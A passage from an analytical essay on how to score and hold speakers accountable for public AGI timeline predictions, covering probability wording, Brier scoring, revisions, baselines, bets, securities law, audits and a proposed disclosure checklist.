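| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Better than even | 60% | 51–65% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Will happen | 100% | 91–100% |

Most of the respondents were native English speakers, and they were unusually well educated, so the general public may disagree even more.

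Official definitions of probability words differ from common usage and from one another. Kucharski notes that British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" for 40 to 50%, which is lower than most people in the quiz assumed. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three official scales, on which "likely" means 66 to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100% at the UN's climate panel and 60 to 90% at NATO. The meaning also depends on the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, perhaps because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is alarming. People who talk about dangerous AI may use the word in the same way.

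The best solution is to ask the speaker for a number. If that fails, an auditor can score the claim under low, middle and high readings chosen in advance. The next table shows these scores for three earlier claims, each matched to the closest phrase from the quiz.

| Claim | Readings | Brier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rose, 1968: fusion "might" reach the grid in roughly 30 years | 15%, 40%, 60% | 0.02, 0.16, 0.36 |
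| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, "more likely than not" | 51%, 60%, 65% | 0.26, 0.36, 0.42 |
| Hassabis, April 2026: AGI within five years "very likely" | 75%, 90%, 95% | If it arrives: 0.06, 0.01, 0.003. If not: 0.56, 0.81, 0.90 |

Good's forecast did worse than a coin toss on every reading of his wording. Rose's date was wrong, but whether he was a bad forecaster depends on what probability he meant by "might". He was sensibly doubtful if he meant 15%, but too optimistic if he meant 60%.

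A single date without a probability has a different ambiguity, because it could be the most likely year, the date by which the event has even odds of happening (the median), or the average. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each year until it does, the most likely year is the first, the median falls in the seventh, and the average wait is ten years. A forecaster could truthfully call next year the most likely one while being 90% sure that the event won't happen then. It would therefore be unfair to score the most likely date in the *AI 2027* scenario as a median. For a stated median, the gap in years between the forecast and the event is a fair score, because forecasters minimise their expected gap by giving their true median.

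Some claims can't be graded on any reading, and dropping them rewards people for being vague. Suppose that of a pundit's 40 predictions, seven were right, three were wrong and 30 were too vague to grade. Dropping the vague ones gives a hit rate of 70%, but if they could be graded, the rate across all 40 could be anywhere from 17.5% to 92.5%. The auditor should report all three counts, and the most useful fact about this pundit is that three-quarters of the predictions couldn't be graded.

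### Conditions, targets and revisions

A conditional claim whose condition fails is void, but the auditor should still list it so that readers can see how often a speaker's conditions fail. Asking for two probabilities is better, one for the condition and one for the event if the condition holds. Suppose a physicist gives a 70% chance that Congress will fund a reactor and an 80% chance that the reactor will work if funded. If Congress refuses, the physicist gets a Brier score of 0.49 for the funding forecast and no score for the reactor. Auditors could have scored ERDA's planners this way if the planners had put probabilities on their five funding paths in 1976.

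This method is proper as long as the forecaster can't influence or reinterpret the condition. AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. There will always be some non-technical delay, so on a strict reading the condition can never hold and nobody can score the forecasts. The condition needs a threshold, such as no law that halts large training runs for more than six months.

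The score of a conditional claim also depends on its wording. If investment collapses and AGI arrives anyway, the claim that AGI would come *if* investment continued is void, but the claim that it would come *only if* investment continued is wrong.

A team's target isn't a forecast, so it shouldn't get a Brier score. The auditor can record whether the team met the target and, if the team was late, by how much, and keep those results separate from the forecasts. If the speaker says how likely the team is to meet the target, that probability is a forecast and can be scored as one.

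When people revise a forecast, an auditor should score every version for as long as it stood. Suppose someone says in January 2024 that there is an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, then cuts this to 5% in July 2026. AGI doesn't arrive. Scoring only the last version gives 0.0025, which is almost perfect. But the 80% stood for 30 of the 36 months, so the average is

(30 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.0025) ÷ 36 = 0.53.

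Weighting each forecast by how long it was held rewards people for updating promptly and stops them from erasing a bad forecast just before the deadline. Kokotajlo's median of late 2029 for an automated coder, which he held for about three months, would carry little weight compared with the forecasts he held longer.

Metaculus averages scores over time in this way, with a safeguard for questions that can resolve early. Its example is whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the average covered only the days before the question resolved, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore fixes each day's weight in advance and gives everyone a score of zero for the days after an early resolution.

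### Comparison with a baseline

In the example, an auditor can judge A's 0.89 and B's 0.90 by comparing them with the scores of simple rules. Someone who said 50% every year would have scored 1.00, and someone who assumed a 10% chance of arrival in each year would have scored 1.01. A and B both beat these rules, but only slightly.

The choice of baseline can change the verdict. A baseline of "it will never happen" would have scored 0 at the end of 2026, better than either forecaster, and 2.00 two years later. Metaculus's standard baseline gives every outcome the same probability. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, but for a date, the baseline depends on the range of years the question allows. An even spread from 2026 to 2100 is easier to beat than one over ten years.

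A more demanding baseline for AGI dates is the public consensus on the day of the claim. Someone who repeats the current Metaculus median may turn out to be accurate but adds no new information. Metaculus's peer score similarly compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question.

### Measures of pace and delay

Several measures used so far aren't proper scores. They include the slip rate, the ratio of actual to predicted waits, the 30% rule of Fye and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of how fast AI has progressed relative to its scenario. They are still useful because they show the direction and size of an error in a form people can apply to the next forecast. Knowing that a company's projects take twice as long as it says helps people adjust its next date, while a Brier score of 0.6 doesn't show how to adjust it.

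The trouble starts when forecasters compete on such measures. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to take two, six or ten years, and the auditor scores the gap between predicted and actual waits as a fraction of the predicted wait. The honest middle answer, six years, has an expected score of

(4/6 + 0 + 4/6) ÷ 3 = 0.44.

An answer of ten years has an expected score of (8/10 + 4/10 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.40, which is better. The rule rewards long predictions because it divides the error by the predicted wait. The 30% rule has the same flaw, since a predicted wait of 20 years gets a margin of six years either way and a predicted wait of ten gets only three.

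A slip rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a forecaster who never changes a wrong date has a perfect slip rate of 0. None of these measures uses the forecaster's probability, so someone who was 55% sure of a date gets the same score as someone who was 99% sure.

Measuring pace also requires knowing the starting point. One of the AI Futures Project's measures was how much AI speeds up AI research. The project later decided that it had overestimated this speed-up at the start of the scenario, so the measured pace looks slow partly because the real starting value was lower than the scenario assumed. It acknowledges that "pace" is a less natural description in that case. The project also graded public concern about AI using a survey that showed no progress, although it believes people are paying much more attention to AI than they were a year earlier. An auditor who averages such figures into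 one number should also publish the individual figures.

### How many claims make a track record?

The AI Forecast Ledger had one hit in five claims, so the confidence interval for its hit rate is very wide. The table shows how the interval narrows with more claims if the hit rate stays at 20% and the claims are independent.

| Record | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.5% to 72% |
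| 4 of 20 | 6% to 44% |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |

A forecaster who is right 70% of the time would still get at most one of five claims right about 3% of the time. The Ledger's five settled claims come from five different people, so no one has a track record in it. After a single miss, the interval for one person's success rate runs from 0% to 97.5%.

The claims aren't independent, either. Four of the five were about what AI would do by 2025, so a single surprise about the speed of progress could have changed several results at once. Repeated claims are even more closely connected. If *n* claims have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

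n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If Musk's six best-known predictions about self-driving cars have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 1.2 independent claims. Musk was wrong again and again, but mostly about one thing, so an auditor should group the claims and score them as revisions of a single forecast. Metaculus similarly gives less weight to closely related questions in its tournaments.

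Proper scores use more information than counts of hits and misses, but they also need large samples. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports a simulation in which one forecaster always gave the true probabilities and the others gave those probabilities with random errors added. In a tournament of 50 questions, the forecaster with the largest errors beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with errors half as large beat it about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time. One reader replied that a difference too small to show up in 100 questions may not matter. The simulation's author answered that being wrong by about ten percentage points does matter, which is surely right for a government deciding how to prepare for AGI.

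AGI can arrive only once, so waiting will never produce a hundred results to score. If a hundred people spread their dates evenly over the next 20 years and AGI arrives in that time, about five of them will name the right year by luck. Their forecasts of nearer milestones would be better evidence of skill, if each person made enough of them and the milestones didn't all depend on the same trend.

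## Which accountability practices could apply to public AGI statements?

Scoring predictions changes behaviour only if somebody records the claims and the speakers care about the results. Nobody is required to do either for public statements about AGI. But people in other fields have found ways to hold each other accountable for the dates they predict, and several of these could work for AGI predictions before AGI arrives.

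| Practice | What the speaker could lose | Whose AGI statements it reaches now |
|---|---|---|
| Archives and public ledgers | Reputation | Anyone the ledger's editors pick |
| Self-grading and scheduled updates | Reputation | Forecasters who volunteer |
| Bets and prediction markets | Money | People who agree to bet |
| Milestone payments | Public funding | Nobody's |
| Delivery contracts with penalties | Money | Nobody's, now that OpenAI and Microsoft have apparently dropped their AGI clause |
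| Securities law | Damages | Companies that sell shares, and their executives |
| Regulators' cases over false AI claims | Fines | Companies, mostly about what their products do today |
| Independent review | Budgets and jobs | Nobody's |

### Archives and ledgers

Saved copies of web pages can be used to check anyone who publishes online, and they were enough to expose the changes in Helion's promises. A ledger also records verdicts on claims, so it needs more safeguards. The AI Forecast Ledger has some good ones, including a grading rule for each claim, links to archived evidence and a dated history of changes. Its editors added Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists on 24 June 2026, withdrew it the next day for a stricter check, and marked it wrong on 2 July. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, checked the verdict blind and agreed.

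Two models can both grade the evidence as meeting a rule even if the rule doesn't fit the claim. The editors' rule tested whether radiologists lost work, not whether software outperformed them. The editors could reduce the risk of such a mismatch by sending the rule to the speaker before grading.

Auditors also choose which claims to grade. The Ledger does include a sceptic, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought human-level AI was about a decade away. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has no category for correct predictions, and it counts missed targets as failed forecasts. For example, it lists as incorrect Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 statement that beating human-level perception and cognition was "one of our goals for the next five to ten years".

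Whoever keeps a ledger can limit selection bias by publishing an inclusion rule before collecting any statements. The rule might cover every dated AGI statement in a fixed list of outlets by the heads of the ten largest AI companies, ten named critics and the ministers responsible for AI in certain countries. The ledger would then include forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress as well as those that overestimated it.

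Some evidence from medicine suggests that this kind of rule works. Researchers could once easily choose after a trial which result to emphasise, but around 2000 they began registering trials publicly in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), compared large American heart and lung trials from before and after that change. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

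### Self-grading and scheduled updates

The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter. Its April 2026 update gave the old and new medians and the reasons for the change, which let outsiders see that part of Kokotajlo's shift came from new measurements and part from being impressed by one AI model. Readers can also enter their own assumptions into the forecasting model.

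But people who grade their own predictions choose the criteria. OpenAI, for example, defined its research intern and then announced that it had met the definition. Voluntary grading also tends to attract people who expect to do well or who care about forecasting for its own sake.

British law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's official economic forecaster, to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. For years it predicted a recovery in productivity that didn't come. In its October 2017 assessment, it announced that it would cut its productivity forecast, and it did so the next month. The requirement forced the forecasters to keep explaining their errors in public, although it didn't prevent them from making similar errors for years.

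Governments could impose the same duty on any department that publishes predicted dates for AGI. Imposing it on companies would be harder, and harder still on academics and critics, who mostly speak for themselves. Journals and conferences could ask authors who forecast AGI to report how their earlier forecasts turned out.

### Bets and prediction markets

A forecaster who bets on a prediction risks losing money by exaggerating. Someone who accepts even odds on an event probably thinks it is at least 50% likely, unless they mainly want the publicity. After Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly challenged him to a $500,000 bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. The investor Damion Hankejh then offered to raise the stakes to $10 million, according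 to Marcus in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk took neither bet, and would have lost the second.

Refusing a bet is weak evidence of doubt, though. Ten million dollars is a trivial sum to Musk, and AGI bets have an unusual problem, because money might matter less in a world with AGI. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI at 60% and stakes $100 at even odds, but expects each dollar to be worth half as much to them if AGI arrives. Their expected gain is

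0.6 × $50 − 0.4 × $100 = −$10,

so a sincere believer would refuse. They would need to be at least 67% sure to accept.

In a prediction market, many people trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens, so its price roughly reflects their estimate of the probability. Long waits distort the price. At 4% interest, a trader certain that AGI would arrive in exactly four years should pay no more than $1 ÷ 1.04⁴, or about 85 cents. Exchanges can correct for this by paying interest on stakes. They also need a criterion for deciding whether the event has happened, and if it is vague, traders bet partly on how the judge will rule.

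Prediction markets inside AI companies might be more useful than public ones because employees know more. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied such markets at companies including Google and Ford. The markets' forecasts had an average squared error as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' experts, but Google's traders were too optimistic. An AI company could run a market on its own milestones and publish the prices after a delay, so that competitors couldn't exploit them. Its employees might still be too optimistic, especially if they own shares.

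### Payment for results

In a milestone programme, a government and a company agree on a list of results, and the government pays for each one after checking it. NASA used this method in 2006 to get private companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station. One of its first two partners, Rocketplane Kistler, missed a fundraising milestone, and NASA ended the agreement after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. The other, SpaceX, planned to finish its test flights in 2009 and reached the station in 2012. Paying by milestone limited NASA's losses on Rocketplane Kistler, but it didn't make SpaceX's schedule accurate.

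The US Energy Department copied this approach for fusion. In 2023 it chose eight companies, including CFS but not Helion, and set aside $46 million for the first 18 months. The companies negotiate their own milestones, starting with outline designs for a pilot plant, and cover more than half the cost. The money for all eight is about 1% of what CFS alone has raised, so it probably has little influence on the dates CFS announces.

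No government pays for AGI this way. A government could attach such payments to public contracts or subsidised computing power, but companies would have reason to game the milestones. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick specially tuned for conversation to a public leaderboard, then released a substantially different version. A government could reduce gaming by having outside testers choose the tasks after the company hands over the system, and by reserving most of the money for results in ordinary use. It should also publish the milestones and their original dates, because companies that negotiate their own milestones can choose easy ones.

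Delivery contracts with penalties, like Helion's, give a company a financial reason to set a date it can meet, without government involvement. The public learns little from them if the parties keep secret what triggers the penalty. An AI company that believes its dates could promise a customer a system that does a particular job by a certain day, with a refund if it fails, and publish those terms. Such a promise would be less informative about general intelligence than an AGI date, but anyone could check whether the company kept it.

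### Securities law

American law forbids companies from misleading investors about important facts, but it gives predictions special protection. Under the safe harbour in *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, investors can't win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labels it as one and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Since either condition is enough, a literal reading protects a predicted date that comes with good warnings, even if the speaker doubted it. Executives can get the same protection for spoken predictions by warning that results might differ and pointing to a document that lists the risks.

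The safe harbour covers only companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and people acting for them. It doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and it doesn't require anyone to update a prediction. Private companies don't get this protection, though they can still face fraud claims when they sell shares. Securities law mostly doesn't apply to academics, officials and critics, because they aren't selling shares.

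Investors have tested these rules by suing over Musk's dates. In 2017 he and Tesla said the company would be able to make 5,000 cars a week, although factory staff had told him the goal was unreasonable. The investors lost in 2021 because, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, the safe harbour can cover aspirational goals that come with meaningful warnings, and disagreement inside a company doesn't prove an intent to deceive.

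Another group of investors sued over what Musk and Tesla said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. In September 2024 a federal judge found that most of the statements fell within the safe harbour, were too general to support a lawsuit or weren't false at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). Electrek reported that Tesla's lawyers had argued that several of the statements about timing and safety were "mere puffing", meaning boasts so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

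The investors lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The judges considered eight statements about timing and held that at least four were clearly opinions, so the investors had to show that Musk didn't honestly believe them. The investors cited what Tesla had told California's regulators in late 2020 and March 2021, but the judges said this couldn't show that Musk's earlier statements were false, and that Tesla had never called his timeline impossible. They also counted Tesla's warnings to investors in its favour. The ruling isn't binding precedent, and the judges were assessing the investors' allegations before any trial.

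The judges in these cases asked whether Musk was lying, whereas an audit would ask whether his forecasts were accurate. Someone who is sincerely wrong every year can keep passing the legal test. That test is reasonable, because people would stop making forecasts if they could be sued for every honest mistake. But the puffery defence makes a vague promise legally safer than a precise one, so speakers who follow legal advice will tend to be vague.

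Tesla customers have separately sued over the company's claim that its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026 an appeals court ruled that they couldn't sue as a group because they couldn't show that every buyer had seen the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the claim was true, and the case continues.

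Securities law now matters more for AGI because Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). If Dario Amodei gives a date for AGI while promoting the offering, the safe harbour won't cover it. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

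A risk warning can be long without being useful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that much of the filing is boilerplate, but that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If that reading is right, investors have good reason to want to know when Anthropic expects the plan to work, how sure it is and what would cause delays. Congress could encourage companies to disclose this by limiting the safe harbour for predicted technology dates to statements that define the predicted event and give the company's previous date for it.

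Some companies would respond by saying nothing. Past experience suggests that legal protection alone doesn't produce better forecasts. Congress created the safe harbour in 1995 partly to get companies to say more about the future, but the SEC found in 1997 that they hadn't used it to give more or better forecasts, according to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*. This was an early finding, and one of the SEC's explanations was the lack of court rulings on how the protection worked. The public would lose less from companies' silence than it seems, because a date with no event or probability attached contains little information.

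### Regulators' cases over AI claims

American regulators have punished companies for exaggerating what their AI does. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission announced a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" but hadn't tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping start-up Nate, with raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed its customers' purchases when workers overseas were making them by hand.

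The charges against Saniger show that enforcement can extend to private companies. But all four cases concerned what a product did at the time, which regulators can check. "We have built AGI" is closer to these cases than "we will build AGI by 2029", and a company that advertised a product as AGI might have to show what testing supported the claim. Greg Brockman's statement that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI would be harder to challenge, because he presented it as an opinion about a term with no agreed definition.

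To challenge a predicted AGI date, regulators would need evidence that the speaker privately expected something else. Internal schedules could provide that evidence, but regulators usually see them only after opening an investigation.

### Independent reviews and the White House auditors

Public laboratories already submit their schedules for outside review. ITER took three years to adopt the realistic timetable its reviewers asked for in 2013. The US Energy Department's reviews had a quicker effect on NCSX, a fusion machine under construction at Princeton. NCSX was originally budgeted at $102 million and due for completion in July 2009. By 2008 the estimated cost had risen to $170 million and the completion date had slipped to August 2013, and the department cancelled the project. Reviews like these work because the people who receive them control the funding.

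In September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an external auditor should assess whether those controls work. The published terms don't require auditors to examine capability forecasts, so an auditor might check how a company measures its current models but not whether its chief executive's predicted dates for AGI are reasonable.

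According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House's December statement describes hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which doesn't widen the auditor's role. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The companies also promised to announce a timeline for their technical safety controls by 31 December, which would give the auditors some dated claims to check.

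The companies could extend the audit to AGI dates by also asking whether the date an executive gives in public matches the one the company uses to plan hiring, computing power and safety work. The auditor could read the plans in confidence and publish only whether the two dates differ by more than a year, which would protect most commercial secrets. A company could write a false plan for the auditor, but it would struggle to make its orders for chips and buildings match the false plan.

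A company that won't show anyone its forecast could still commit to it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Changing even one word changes the code, so the company could reveal the forecast years later and prove that the text was unaltered. It would have to register a single forecast, because otherwise it could publish hashes for a dozen dates and reveal only the most accurate one.

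### RAND's recommendations

Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations in their RAND study, three of them about how governments should use forecasts. They recommend that planners prepare for a range of scenarios instead of relying on one date, decide in advance what evidence would make them change course, and ask forecasters how the dates would move under different policies. One suggested trigger for changing course is AI automating more than half of AI research.

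The other five concern the forecasting itself. The study recommends a wider range of methods and independent checks on influential models, including attempts to break their assumptions and regular comparisons of their forecasts with what happened. It says the institutions doing this work should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and spread across universities, civil society and governments. It also recommends permanent funding for capability tests outside the AI companies, with questions that developers can't see in advance, and faster monitoring than annual reports allow.

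Recent conflicts of interest are part of the case for independence. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't learn this until OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Outside testers also often get substantially lower scores than developers report. This is good evidence for independent testing of AI systems, but the evidence that independent checks would make AGI forecasts more accurate is weaker. The study relies mostly on comparisons with more mature fields, such as weather forecasting and macroeconomic modelling, and it acknowledges that AGI forecasters have no resolved AGI forecasts to learn from.

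The last recommendation is that AI companies track how much of their own research AI does, in a standard format they could share. According to the study, companies are likely to resist acting alone because they fear competitors and regulators, so it suggests voluntary agreements or government help. In October 2026, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation went further and proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such figures would help outsiders check claims about automated research, though they wouldn't show when AGI will arrive.

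The eight recommendations don't include asking individual speakers to account for the AGI dates they predict in public. Better institutions would give journalists something to compare those dates with, but Musk or Hassabis could still name a year without giving a probability.

The study also warns that forecasts can change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth in the number of transistors on a chip became an industry target, and he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A prediction that AGI will arrive soon could similarly attract the money that makes it come true, or alarm a government into delaying AGI. This is a reason to record a speaker's influence over the outcome, but the predictions are still worth scoring. Someone who expects a warning to change policy can give one probability assuming governments act and another assuming they don't.

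### A minimum disclosure for AGI dates

The following list draws on the practices above and the record of fusion and AI forecasts. No organisation has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole, but evidence supports some of its parts.

| Item | What the speaker states | Evidence that it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A test that somebody else could apply | Strong. Two descriptions of full automation gave survey dates 69 years apart |
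| Probability | A number for at least one deadline | Strong. People read "realistic possibility" as anything from 25% to 80% |
| Conditions | What the forecast assumes, with thresholds | Moderate. Auditors could check the 1976 fusion plan because it included budgets |
| Financial interest | Shares, salary, funding or sales that depend on people believing the date | Mixed, for the reasons below |
| Last revision | The previous date and event, and the reason for the change | Moderate. Saved copies exposed Helion's changes, but only after somebody looked |
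| Next review | When the speaker will confirm or change the forecast | Weak. A few forecasters do this, but nobody has measured the effect |

Disclosing a financial interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Readers should still know who profits from a prediction about AGI, but they should also look at how the speaker's past predictions turned out.

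An executive could cover all six items in about half a minute:

"I think there's a 50% chance that by the end of 2030 one AI system will outperform professionals on a random sample of digital work. I'm assuming no law stops large training runs for more than six months. I own shares in a company that builds these systems. In March I said 2032, but I moved the date up because AI is completing longer tasks than I expected. I'll review this forecast in June."

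The same list applies to officials, academics, and critics who say AGI is decades away. A critic's financial interest might be a book or a paid newsletter. Someone who has no idea when AGI will come can say so and give a wide range.

Journalists could apply a matching rule by asking for all six items whenever they report an AGI date, and stating which ones the speaker declined to give. A short sentence such as "She gave no probability" shows readers what is missing, which partly addresses the worry that speakers will respond to the rule by being vague. The headline should name the event and keep any "might". In 1968, readers of Rose's forecast saw "Power within 30 years" above a much more cautious passage. If there is room for only one extra fact, it should usually be the speaker's previous date, which the journalist can look up without anyone's cooperation.
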